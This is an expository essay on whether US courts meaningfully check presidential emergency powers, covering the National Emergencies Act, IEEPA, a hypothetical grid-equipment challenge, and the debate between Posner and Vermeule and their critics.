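# Whether Courts Meaningfully Check Executives During Declared Emergencies

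## What is a declared emergency, and what would count as a check on it?

A declared emergency is a government's formal statement that a crisis exists, which gives the government powers it does not ordinarily have. Wars, epidemics and bank failures have prompted declarations, and the United States has also declared emergencies over foreign coups, drug trafficking and the trade deficit. The usual reason for allowing them is that a legislature may need months to pass a law. The usual worry is that an executive will declare an emergency where there is none, or keep the powers after the crisis ends. Courts are among the few bodies that can order an executive to stop. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether courts do so in practice and whether they should.

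### Where the powers come from

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause and does not give the president broad extra powers in a crisis. It does allow the government to suspend habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge examine the grounds of detention) during rebellion or invasion, and it lets Congress provide for calling out the militia. Justice Robert Jackson thought the omission was deliberate, writing in 1952 that the framers suspected "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". He was explaining why the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies his warning to President Trump.

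Most emergency power in the United States therefore comes from statutes. Congress passes laws giving the president powers that he can use only after declaring an emergency. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, have listed about 150 such powers, many of which no president has ever used, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Some are grave, such as the power to call up military reservists, while others are obscure, such as one mentioned in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* that waives the rules on disposing of garbage at sea. No statute defines "emergency" in general, so the president is the first to decide whether one exists.

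The procedure comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Three years earlier, a Senate committee had found four old emergencies still in effect. Becky Little, writing for History.com, lists them as Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, one that Truman declared and two that Richard Nixon declared. The committee also identified 470 powers that Congress had given to presidents in past crises and never formally taken back, according to *National Emergencies*, a backgrounder from The Conference Board, a business research group. The Act (official text on govinfo) set rules for new declarations and, two years after it took effect, ended all powers that rested on the old ones.

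Under those rules the president declares the emergency, names the statutes he means to use, and sends the declaration to Congress. It lapses after a year unless he publishes a renewal notice. Congress can vote to end it at any time, and every six months each house is supposed to meet to consider such a vote. Presidents routinely renew emergencies. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reported that in September 2026 President Trump extended, for the 25th consecutive year, the emergency George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It also notes that earlier reports found no evidence of Congress properly carrying out its six-monthly duty.

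Congress's power to end an emergency by vote was once stronger. As passed in 1976, the National Emergencies Act let the House and Senate end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against his will now takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither override attempt succeeded.

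Only one emergency has ended by joint resolution, judging from the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a table of every declaration since 1979. President Biden signed that resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start enacting tighter limits. Until it does, people who object to an emergency that the president wants to keep will usually have to go to court.

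The Brennan Center's table lists 91 declarations as of June 24, 2026. Its status notes show at least 47 still in force. A handful more are doubtful because no president formally renewed or ended them, so the total can only be put at about 50. (The Preamble counted 48 in early 2026, and The Conference Board counted 52 in June 2025.) Few Americans would recognize most of these as emergencies. The oldest still in force dates from the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, and the typical one is a sanctions program against a foreign government or group.

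All but three of the 52 emergencies that The Conference Board counted rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The statute lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Besides declaring an emergency, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Emergencies under IEEPA last nearly nine years on average. President Trump also used the statute to impose tariffs, until the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorize them.

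The main powers of the Defense Production Act of 1950, or DPA, need no emergency declaration. Its first title lets the president require companies to put certain contracts ahead of their other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities, where he thinks this necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense". Another title lets him build up industrial capacity with loans, purchases and subsidies. A declared emergency mostly affects secondary matters. For instance, it lets him waive some of the findings he must otherwise make before spending the money. The Defense Department alone uses the priority power more than 300,000 times a year, according to Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a policy brief on applying the Act to AI. Baker also notes that the Act has produced little litigation. Outside the review of foreign investments, most of the leading cases date from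 the 1950s, so modern judges have had few occasions to decide how far these powers reach.

### The power grid emergency of August 2026

On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage transmission network and the power stations that keep it running. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), invokes IEEPA and calls the foreign supply of grid equipment an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the phrase the statute requires. His reasons were that foreign equipment might contain hidden means of remote access, and that dependence on foreign suppliers could leave the country short of parts if trade broke down. He added that data centers, AI and defense production had made the country more dependent on reliable electricity since his first term.

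The order bans buying, importing or installing foreign-made grid equipment when the Secretary of Energy determines that a "Covered Foreign Entity" is behind the supplier and that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, a risk of catastrophic harm or some other unacceptable danger. These entities include countries under a US arms embargo and others whose conduct the Secretary judges harmful to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary may also require owners to monitor, disconnect or remove equipment already in place, after considering reliability and the supply of replacements. He has 120 days, until December 24, to publish any rules he needs, and he must report to Congress.

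The declared emergency is a standing weakness in the grid, and the grounds include no blackout or attack in 2026. President Trump had already declared an emergency over the same weakness in May 2020. President Biden suspended that order for 90 days in January 2021, and the Brennan Center found no sign that any president formally renewed or ended it afterwards. A challenger would surely ask how urgent the threat can be if the government let the earlier declaration lapse for five years, but it is harder to get a judge to consider that question.

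### How a challenge reaches judgment

Suppose the Secretary orders a utility to disconnect Chinese-made battery inverters (devices that convert a battery's output into grid current) that it installed in 2023. The utility cannot base its suit on the order itself, because the order carries the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court. The utility has to argue instead that the Secretary violated IEEPA, the Constitution, or the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

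Anyone who sues must first have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The utility has such an injury because it must pay for new inverters. If a citizen sues merely because he thinks the emergency is bogus, the judge will dismiss his case for lack of standing without deciding whether he is right. Even a utility can sue too soon, if the Secretary has not yet ordered anything.

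A full case may take a year or more, so the utility will ask for a preliminary injunction, which freezes the Secretary's order while the case runs. The judge considers whether the utility will probably win, whether it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, which side would suffer the greater hardship, and where the public interest lies. If she grants the injunction, the government can ask the court of appeals, and then the Supreme Court, for a stay, which suspends her ruling until the appeal is over. These interim decisions can come within days, sometimes with little explanation. In an emergency they may matter more than the final judgment, because the inverters may be gone before the case ends.

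Most cases reach the merits only then, when the judge decides whether the Secretary had the power he used and used it lawfully. If the utility wins, the judge chooses a remedy, which may be to set the order aside, forbid the Secretary to enforce it, or simply declare it unlawful. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to confine injunctions to what the parties before them need for complete relief, so one utility's injunction may not protect other utilities. The loser can appeal and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though the Court declines most such requests. If the Secretary withdraws his order before the case ends, the government can ask the court to dismiss the suit as moot, which may leave the legal question unanswered.

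### Degrees of deference

A court that reaches the merits still has to decide how far to defer to the government, meaning how far to accept the government's judgment of fact or law in place of its own.

In ordinary review, the judge interprets IEEPA for herself, as the Supreme Court required of federal judges reviewing agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). She also checks whether the Secretary's evidence supports his finding that the inverters could help a saboteur. A more deferential judge still interprets the statute for herself, but she accepts the Secretary's prediction if he offers a plausible reason, because he has intelligence reports and expert staff that she lacks. A judge may defer further and ask only whether the stated reason looks legitimate on its face, not whether it is the real one. At the extreme, she leaves it to the president to decide whether a threat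 exists. The same utility could therefore win or lose on the same evidence, depending on how much the judge defers.

The degree of deference can also vary between questions in the same case. A judge may defer heavily on whether a danger exists but hardly at all on whether Congress granted the power, so it matters a good deal which question the challenger makes central to the complaint. Review can be stricter than usual when a measure burdens certain constitutional rights, such as free speech, and the government must then justify the measure. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend the accommodation thesis, which holds that judges do and should relax their review in an emergency.

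### Four tests for a meaningful check

A tally of government defeats would be a poor measure of whether courts restrain an executive, because it leaves out the cases that judges never decided and the rulings that came too late or that officials worked around. Four questions give a better picture:

1. Does a court reach the merits?
2. Does it rule against the government?
3. Does it do so while the emergency lasts?
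4. Does the ruling change what the government does?

A court reaches the merits when it decides whether the government had the legal power it claimed. A dismissal for lack of standing does not count. A preliminary injunction counts only in part, because the judge is predicting the answer and a higher court may suspend the order within a week.

Ruling against the government is the crudest of the four. A court that carefully examines a lawful measure and upholds it has done its job, so one such ruling proves little. If courts uphold nearly everything for years, either the government is keeping to the law or the judges are not examining its measures closely, and the results alone don't show which.

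A ruling should count as timely if the threat the government cited still exists and the government still relies on the measure. The legal duration of the emergency is a poor test, because the emergency declared in September 2001 is still officially in effect, and a ruling tomorrow about a detention from that autumn would fall within it.

Whether a ruling changes conduct is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires guessing what officials would have done without it. After a ruling, they may comply, delay, or do the same thing under another statute. They may also have been about to drop the policy anyway.

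In the utility's case, a court could rule against the government on the merits, and in time, without changing what happens at the substation. Say the trial judge grants an injunction, an appeals court stays it three weeks later, and the utility disconnects its inverters and sells them for scrap. Fourteen months later, with the emergency still in force and the Secretary still fearing sabotage, the appeals court rules for the utility. It holds that IEEPA reaches only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and that the utility had paid for its inverters in full and owned them outright. But the Secretary has meanwhile issued the same instruction under a different statute, so the inverters stay off the grid.

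Suppose instead that the trial judge sounds skeptical at the first hearing, the Secretary withdraws his order, and the court dismisses the case as moot. The utility keeps its inverters, but the court never rules on the merits, so a count of executive defeats would not include the case.

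## Why do some scholars hold that courts should defer?

Posner and Vermeule made the best-known case for deference, which grew out of the debate after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they sorted existing opinion into two views. On the accommodation view, constitutional limits should loosen during an emergency so that the executive can act forcefully. On the strict view, the rules should stay the same.

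The strict and accommodating views differ less than they seem to. Many constitutional tests already weigh the government's reasons, so a strict judge can allow a search after a bombing that she would have forbidden the week before. An accommodating judge would allow more. She might rule that an emergency exists and switch to a lenient test, or she might keep the usual test and give the government's interest more weight. Posner and Vermeule do not choose between these methods in the 2003 article, because they are interested in how much the judge defers.

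In their book *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that judges should neither second-guess security policy nor block it on constitutional grounds, because people will on the whole be better off if judges stand aside. In *Online Symposium* (Posner and Vermeule 2007), a debate about the book on a law blog, they reduce the case to two claims. The first is that governments constantly trade rights against other things people care about, such as security. The second is that in an emergency the executive is better placed than judges or legislators to make the trade.

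### The security–liberty frontier

Posner and Vermeule assume that security and liberty both add to people's welfare, so that no sensible government would pursue one regardless of the other. Some policies are wasteful, and a government that changed them could give people more of both. Once it has removed the waste, it can increase either one only by reducing the other. The policies with no waste left form what Posner and Vermeule call the security–liberty frontier, and the tradeoff thesis is the claim that this frontier exists.

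Take a city that wants to keep bombs off its subway and has four policies to choose from. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Bags searched per day | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Random searches | 1,000 | 10 |
| Light searches guided by sniffer dogs | 500 | 14 |
| Moderate searches guided by sniffer dogs | 1,000 | 20 |
| Heavy searches guided by sniffer dogs | 3,000 | 30 |

Random searches lie inside the frontier because the city could search half as many people and prevent 14 deaths instead of 10 if dogs chose the bags. The three policies that use dogs lie on the frontier. If the city already does moderate searches, it would have to open 2,000 more bags a day to prevent ten more deaths a year, and halving the number of searches would lead to six more deaths.

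Which efficient policy on the frontier is best depends on how many searches people will accept to save a life. Suppose residents will accept every additional 2,000 searches a day only if they save at least 15 lives a year. Moderate searches are then the right choice, because heavy searches would save only ten more lives a year. If a bomb goes off at a station and the police learn that attacks have become twice as likely, every policy in the table prevents twice as many deaths. Heavy searches now save 20 more lives a year than moderate ones, so the city should switch to them. When the threat falls back, it should return to moderate searches.

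In the passages of their book that appear in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), Posner and Vermeule write that a "rational" and "well-functioning" government would make both moves. They mean a government that makes no systematic errors, works for everyone's welfare, and is as willing to relax its measures after an emergency as it was to tighten them.

Some critics object that many real policies are not on the frontier. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replied that this is consistent with the tradeoff thesis. He is right as a matter of logic, since the table also includes random searches, which are off the frontier. But if the city is doing random searches, a judge who forbids them might lead it to use dogs instead, and everyone would gain. The frontier alone therefore can't show that judges should defer, and Posner and Vermeule also need a claim about what judges can know.

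### What judges can and cannot know

These scholars claim that in few or no areas of emergency policy do officials choose badly on average and judges do better. The law professor Gary Lawson lays out their reasons in a sympathetic essay, *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times* (2007). One is that a judge's mistakes do more harm in an emergency. If she wrongly insists on a warrant before a drug raid, some drugs get away, but if she does so before agents break up a plot to destroy buildings in New York, thousands of people may die.

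Judges also know less than the government. They are generalists, and their insulation from politics cuts them off from information about new threats. Emergencies differ from each other, so the precedents judges usually rely on may be of little use. A judge will sometimes guess better than the government, but Posner and Vermeule regard that as luck, and she cannot tell which of her guesses are better.

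Posner later added an argument about secrecy in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*. He describes the executive as a hierarchy that can move fast, keep secrets and call on people trained to deal with threats, while Congress and the courts are open by nature and would lose much of their value if they worked in secret. He thinks fears of an uncontrolled president are overdone, because presidents have strong electoral reasons to act in the public interest. Even if a president hides how he fights terrorism, voters will still see attacks that kill civilians. Elections protect security better than liberty, however, since voters see a bombing at once but may not learn of a secret wiretap for years.

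Posner and Vermeule's argument does not require them to think that any particular policy was wise, and they claim no expertise on the point. Louis Fisher, a scholar of presidential war powers, asked in *Online Symposium* (2007) why they then presume that the executive is right, and noted that they would not even judge the wartime internment of Japanese Americans on its merits. Vermeule's answer, quoted in *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (2007) on the law blog Opinio Juris, was that people who cannot judge results can still judge training, resources and expertise. For example, a patient can sensibly trust his doctor's diet over a diet guru's without knowing which is better. Posner also insisted, as The Volokh Conspiracy, another law blog, reported, that what matters is how the presidency performs as an institution, not the record of one president, because Congress and the courts will have to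 deal with many presidents.

Posner and Vermeule conclude that a judge who hears a constitutional challenge during an emergency should uphold the measure if it has "any rational basis", meaning any reason that a sensible official could accept. They say judges would then almost always defer. In the subway example, judges would easily uphold heavy searches. They would also uphold random searches, which waste both liberty and lives, because a sensible official could believe that they stop some bombs. Posner and Vermeule accept that executives will sometimes abuse their powers, but think executive discretion may be worth the abuses.

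The second half of *Terror in the Balance* extends the reasoning to measures that most constitutional lawyers would oppose. According to Opinio Juris's summary, Posner and Vermeule call coercive interrogation, including some that amounts to torture, a grave moral evil, but argue that its moral harm stays constant in an emergency while its possible benefits rise. They would regulate it as the law regulates police shootings, with rules set in advance, punishment for officials who use it without good justification, and immunity for those who act in good faith. They also see nothing unusual in censorship or reduced procedural rights, and point to episodes of both in American history.

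Posner has since acknowledged a strong and a weak form of the deference thesis. Almost nobody believes that courts should impose exactly the same limits in an emergency as at other times, or that the executive should have no limits at all, so much of the disagreement is over degree. He still opposes fixed rules, though, because the emergencies that call for deference are unprecedented, unlike transfusions, which are routine enough for hospitals to write a protocol.

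### Panic, democratic failure and the ratchet

If officials erred in a predictable direction during emergencies, judges might still do some good by leaning the other way. Much of *Terror in the Balance* argues that officials' errors are not predictable in this way.

The panic theory holds that fear makes officials and voters overestimate the danger and underestimate the harm to liberty. Posner and Vermeule give four answers. Fear can sharpen attention and overcome inertia. Even if it does cloud judgment, it may not influence policy much more in emergencies than at other times. Judges can panic too, and they could not correct for the effects of fear without making the country less secure. People may also panic about losing their liberties, so fear does not always favor restricting them.

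Lawson argues that all such theories depend on a baseline. If courts penalize a law firm 25 percent more often this year than last, the firm has become too aggressive only if last year's conduct was about right, because it may have been too timid before. Likewise, if the city was searching too few subway bags before the bombing, a frightened council that orders more searches may be correcting an old mistake. Critics who call the new searches excessive therefore need to say how many would have been right. But anyone who thinks the response sensible needs a figure too, so the argument shifts the burden of proof without showing that officials get the number right.

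According to the democratic failure theory, courts should closely examine harsh measures whose burden falls on a minority, because a majority can vote for them. The Supreme Court suggested such scrutiny for laws aimed at minorities in a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Posner and Vermeule (2005) reply in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that such failures are no more likely in emergencies than at other times and that judges are worse placed to correct them. According to the *Virginia Law Review* note *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, they concede that minorities lose in emergencies but argue that minorities lose in normal times as well. Majorities could also favor too much liberty. If terrorists mainly attack cities, suburban voters may prefer lax security because other people would bear the risk. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that judges should distrust a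 president who acts alone more than one who acts under a statute, so their case for deference extends beyond claims of individual rights.

According to the ratchet theory, governments gain powers in each emergency and never fully give them back, so they enter the next emergency with more power. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. They attribute the long growth of the American presidency to technology and demographic change, and point out that individual rights may have grown over time too.

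They nevertheless predicted in 2007 that the powers of the "war on terror" would last. They thought September 11 had permanently enlarged the presidency at the expense of Congress and the courts, because terrorists could now reach the United States and kill more people than before. They wrote that no future president would cut back the Bush administration's practices. They were largely right about surveillance and detention but not about interrogation, since President Obama, in his first week in office, limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. They argue that powers persist because the danger does, while the ratchet theory holds that powers persist whether or not the danger does. A power that outlives an attack is therefore little evidence for either explanation unless someone can show that the danger has passed.

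Vermeule (2008) asks a similar question about legislatures. He grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* lists the three statutes he examined: Congress's September 2001 authorization of military force, the USA PATRIOT Act, and Britain's Terrorism Act of 2006, which followed the London bombings. Posner notes that even after September 11 Congress did not give the president every power he asked for.

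Posner and Vermeule (2004) went further in *Emergencies and Political Change*, arguing that emergency policies may be better than ordinary ones. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet had warned that politicians exploit crises to pass what the public would otherwise reject. Posner and Vermeule answered that crises also break up bad arrangements. The Civil War ended slavery, the Depression led to Social Security, and the Second World War brought women into jobs that men had held. Judges may defer partly because they sense that the public has united behind its leaders and that the resulting changes are often good. But those reforms mostly came from Congress, constitutional amendments or years of administration, so they are weaker evidence that a court should uphold a detention order in the first weeks of a war.

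### Whether courts defer and whether they should

*Terror in the Balance*, in an opening passage quoted by Fisher, describes emergencies this way: "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." It adds that judges become bolder when the emergency fades. This historical claim can be tested against case records, though Lawson points out a complication. If judges become more lenient and officials respond by overreaching, the government may lose more cases even though courts are deferring more.

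Someone also has to decide when the emergency ended. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled against the military commissions President Bush had set up to try detainees. Posner and Vermeule called the decision "a typical reassertion of judicial muscle after an emergency has run its course". They admitted in 2007 that they weren't sure the emergency had run its course, but thought *Hamdan* could be read as a sign that it had. If rulings against the president are evidence that an emergency is over, no ruling can count as resistance during one. The end date has to be based on something else, such as the state of the threat.

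The claim that courts should defer depends on other premises:

1. Some security measures cost liberty and are worth the cost.
2. Officials strike the balance no worse in emergencies than they usually do.
3. Judges cannot pick out bad measures well enough to make up for the good ones they would block.
4. The judge's disadvantage grows in an emergency, because delay costs more and the threat is unfamiliar.

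Without the fourth premise, the argument would favor deference at all times. The Harvard scholar James Bradley Thayer proposed roughly this in 1893, when he urged courts to strike down laws only for very clear mistakes.

None of these premises is about what courts have done, so a person can agree that judges defer and still think it a disgrace. The history does matter for the third premise, because if judges rarely intervene during emergencies, there is little evidence of what happens when they do.

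### Politics where law runs out

If judges defer, something else has to stop a president who abuses his powers. In 2007, Posner and Vermeule mentioned elections, political competition and some public scrutiny as checks. Their next book on the subject, *The Executive Unbound*, gives a fuller answer.

Vermeule introduced it on the legal blog Balkinization (2011) with a passage from the historian Thomas Macaulay. Macaulay contrasted the Caesars, who ruled as despots while keeping republican forms, with England's Tudors, who faced weak legal checks but knew that the nation would rise against them if they went too far. Posner and Vermeule think the American presidency has features of both.

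These scholars begin by arguing that legal limits on the executive have failed. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they treat statutes written to control particular presidential powers, such as the War Powers Act of 1973, as dead letters. They think the Administrative Procedure Act has lasted longer only because judges apply it flexibly enough to let the government do what it needs to do. Yet they also believe that the executive is in some ways more constrained than ever, because "politics and public opinion" block at least the worst abuses. A president needs people to believe him, so if voters distrust him, he may limit his own power, for instance by appointing members of the other party or giving up control of an investigation.

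*Hail to the Tyrant* (Healy 2011), a libertarian's review of the book, reports that it opens by announcing that Americans live in an age "after the separation of powers". Healy finds the descriptive half of the argument quite strong but thinks the book goes badly astray in concluding that it is also good for a president to be unconstrained by law. Even the descriptive half leaves room for courts to matter indirectly, since a judge's ruling may persuade the public that a president has gone too far.

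### Does the Constitution require deference?

Posner and Vermeule think the original constitutional design, with its fairly weak president, suited the eighteenth century but fits modern conditions badly. Because they do not claim that the framers wanted courts to defer, their argument leaves out judges who consider themselves bound by the Constitution's original meaning. Lawson wrote his essay partly to persuade those judges.

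He first rejects general deference. He argues that the three branches have equal authority to interpret the Constitution, and that the text leaves a decision to someone's own judgment in only five places, such as the clause that lets the president recommend whatever measures he judges necessary. So a judge has no standing duty to accept the president's view of the law, but she may give it weight as evidence when the president is better placed to know the answer.

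Lawson adds that much of the Constitution's text applies differently as events change. The Fourth Amendment, for example, forbids "unreasonable" searches. Officers who break into a farmhouse without a warrant and seize papers have probably violated it, but they may not have if the country is at war and suspected enemy agents have been going in and out of the house for four hours. Lawson thinks this is a strong reason to expect courts to uphold more government action in a crisis, and that the case for a more lenient standard of review is weaker. But a supporter of strict enforcement could accept the farmhouse example, because the rule is the same in both cases.

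In *Originalism and Emergencies*, Vermeule and Posner (2007) doubted that originalists and others could agree on deference for long. They argued that if judges follow the original meaning because doing so generally has good results, then judges should follow it less in emergencies, when the results may be bad, and should also rely less on tradition. This argument is consistent with a case for deference based on its consequences, but it means Vermeule and Posner cannot defend deference simply by pointing out that American judges have long practiced it.

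### Three other positions

Chief Justice William Rehnquist's *All the Laws but One* (1998) traces the treatment of civil liberties from Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus through the two world wars. Rehnquist thought courts were poorly suited to deciding whether a measure is a military necessity because their procedures are slow and their rules of evidence strict. He considered it largely academic to ask whether judicial restraint in wartime is desirable, since he saw no reason to think that future presidents or justices would behave differently from earlier ones. Still, he expected and wanted judges to examine the government's claims more closely than they once had, which would mean pressing it for its reasons more than a rational-basis test requires. He concluded that the laws would not be silent in wartime but would speak with "a somewhat different voice".

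Oren Gross, a law professor, worried about accommodation because when judges stretch the Constitution to fit an emergency, the precedent may distort the law in normal times (as described in Bradley 2013). In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposed that courts leave the law as it is. An official who believed that the country's safety required an illegal act could commit it, but he would have to admit it openly and let the public decide how to respond. Legislators could pass a law to protect him, prosecutors could decline to charge him, a jury could acquit him, and voters could re-elect him or throw him out. Not knowing how they would react should make him hesitate.

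Thomas Jefferson did something close to this in 1807. After a British warship attacked the USS *Chesapeake*, he bought munitions without an appropriation from Congress and then asked Congress to approve the spending. However, the plan depends on officials admitting they broke the law, and an official who keeps an illegal program secret never submits it to anyone's judgment.

Justice Jackson had raised a similar worry in 1944, in his dissent from *Korematsu v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson agreed with much of what Posner and Vermeule would later say about judges. He thought courts could not intelligently appraise military decisions, and he did not suggest that they should have interfered with the Army. But he was alarmed that they had approved the exclusion. A military order, however unconstitutional,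 would probably last no longer than the emergency, but a judicial opinion justifying it would leave behind a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon". Each time judges repeated the principle, they would embed it more deeply and stretch it to new purposes. This could be the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule say ratchet theorists never supply.

Justice Jackson voted to free Fred Korematsu, whom a court had convicted of staying in his home city after the Army ordered Japanese Americans to leave. Jackson thought judges should refuse to enforce such an order but should not try to stop the military from carrying it out. If the Army had come for Korematsu again, Jackson's opinion would have given judges no clear ground for stopping it.

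## What do critics say is wrong with that argument?

Most critics of *Terror in the Balance* do not share Posner and Vermeule's low opinion of what judges can do in a crisis, though Justice Jackson and Oren Gross did. Some object to how the book weighs liberty against security. Others argue that officials make better security decisions when a judge may ask for their reasons. A few, such as Bruce Ackerman, distrust both the executive and the courts in an emergency and would write new rules for both.

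### Whose liberty, and whose security?

Before the book came out, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised this question in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), reprinted in the collection *Civil Rights and Security* (2017). He argued that after September 11 most Americans' liberties barely changed, while a small minority, largely Muslim and Arab men, lost a good deal of theirs for the sake of everyone else's safety. Yet people talked as if the whole country were giving up a little liberty to become a little safer.

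The invented subway table hides this because it counts liberty in bags searched per day. Suppose a million people ride the subway and officers search 1,000 bags a day. If the officers choose riders evenly, each rider can expect a search about once in three years. If they search only the 10,000 young men who look Middle Eastern to them, each of those men can expect a search every ten days. Both policies involve 1,000 searches a day, so the table treats them as equally harmful to liberty. The philosopher David Luban objects in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security* (2014) that swapping someone else's rights for one's own security "is no trade-off".

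The law professor Stephen Holmes argues in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that people who talk about balancing liberty against security are also selective about which liberties to limit. He notes that supporters of executive discretion seldom propose limiting the freedom to sell missiles or computer circuits abroad, although roadside bombs contain such circuits. They prefer to cut the rights of suspects, which their political opponents care about more.

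One answer is that the burden was light by historical standards. The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) contrasts the 120,000 Japanese Americans whom the government interned with the fewer than 5,000 people it rounded up after September 11, all of them aliens, and claims that it released them all within weeks. But in 2003 the Justice Department's Inspector General had found that the FBI took an average of 80 days to clear each of the 762 immigration detainees he studied. And if every detainee was an alien, the comparison tends to support Waldron.

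A better answer is that the tradeoff thesis allows Posner and Vermeule to count a loss more heavily when it falls on a few people. But officials would have to apply the extra weight, and they have less electoral reason to do so for noncitizens, who can't vote.

### What does the lost liberty buy?

Waldron also doubted that every loss of liberty makes people safer. After an attack, a crackdown may satisfy the public's wish to see the government act without preventing anything, so he wanted evidence about the particular measure. A government with more power to detain people is also more dangerous itself, he argued, so people protected from terrorists may be less protected from the police. Part of the trouble is that nobody has defined "security" with much care, and in *Safety and Security* Waldron suspects that this vagueness is dangerous when people discuss trade-offs.

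Holmes calls the assumption that security rises whenever liberty falls "hydraulic". He worries that it distorts policy, because leaders who have no good measure of progress against terrorism can point to angry civil libertarians as proof that they are being tough. Hiring more linguists would also help, but it draws no protests, so voters never hear about it.

He argues that most hard choices in counterterrorism are between one kind of security and another. American intelligence agencies hesitated to hire native speakers of Arabic, Farsi and Pashto because many had relatives in countries where background checks were difficult. The agencies risked employing a compromised agent if they hired them and failing to understand the enemy if they didn't. Nobody's civil liberties were at stake either way. If choices like this matter most, suspending due process may add little to security even when it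 helps.

Vermeule would say that a policy that reduces liberty without increasing security falls inside the frontier, and he adds that no critic has produced a well-defined alternative to the tradeoff thesis. In a response, *On trading off security and liberty* (2011), a law blogger accepts the frontier in principle but doubts that anyone can find it. The curve may have sudden drops, where a modest gain in security requires a drastic loss of liberty, and officials may never know whether they have reached the frontier. The blogger would therefore lean toward keeping existing liberties.

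Uncertainty does not obviously favor liberty, though. Evidence about a new threat tends to arrive late, so a rule that demanded proof first would block good measures along with bad ones. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, like Waldron, rejects the image of a balance between liberty and security, but for a reason that helps the government, which is that people need personal safety before they can have liberty. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) acknowledges that his earlier article had not directly addressed whether rights are worth anything without security.

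Fifteen years after the September 11 attacks, Vermeule (2016) concluded in *Trading Liberty for Security* that American policy had given up "some liberty for greater gains in security". Waldron would ask how anyone knows this. Terrorists did not repeat an attack on that scale in those years, but that alone can't show how much the new powers contributed.

### Rules in the emergency room

Holmes argues that urgency can be a reason to follow rules. He began thinking about emergency rules when his daughter lay in a coma after a fall and two nurses hurried in to give her a transfusion. They checked the blood type on the bag against her chart by reading both aloud, then swapped roles and did it again. They knew that delay was dangerous, but they took the time because people under pressure make mistakes without noticing.

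Posner and Vermeule warn that in an emergency "procedural excess can be disastrous", and they stress that the threats are unfamiliar. Holmes treats urgency and unfamiliarity as separate problems. A hemorrhage is urgent but familiar, so hospital staff can rehearse a response. Nuclear terrorism is unfamiliar, but it will remain a danger for decades, which leaves time to consult people and correct mistakes. On this reasoning, the case for executive discretion is strongest only when a threat is both new and immediate.

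Posner objects that hospitals can write a protocol for transfusions because transfusions are routine. That objection works against rules such as "always wash your hands", but less well against rules about how to decide, such as "always get a second opinion" before major surgery. Holmes concedes that nobody can specify in advance every case in which the government may hold a person without charge. But the law can specify the steps officials must take first. Habeas corpus is such a rule, since it makes the government explain the detention to a judge.

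His main evidence is Guantánamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba where the Bush administration held terrorism suspects. The United States paid bounties to Afghan militias and Pakistani border guards for captured "terrorists", which gave them a reason to hand over anyone they could find. The government held no individual hearings when it took custody, so its scarce interrogators spent time on men who knew little or nothing. Early hearings might have protected the innocent and helped the interrogators.

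A defender of deference could accept all this and still argue for keeping judges out. Hospitals write and follow their own protocols without a judge present, and the executive could likewise require a second opinion from its own lawyers. Outsiders can also do harm, and one of Holmes's own footnotes gives an example. In Michigan, a five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in intensive care units by two-thirds within three months, and then a federal research office stopped it because patients hadn't given informed consent.

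Holmes answers that officials who keep secrets from Congress and the courts also keep them from each other. The Bush administration hid some decisions from its own State Department until it was too late to reverse them, so officials might never have asked for an internal second opinion. He also rejects Posner and Vermeule's comparison of the executive alone with a court alone, because even if the executive does better, it may do better still with a court checking its work. This is a fair criticism of the logic, but it needs cases in which review improved a decision, and Guantánamo shows only what happened without review.

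### Why trust officials more than judges?

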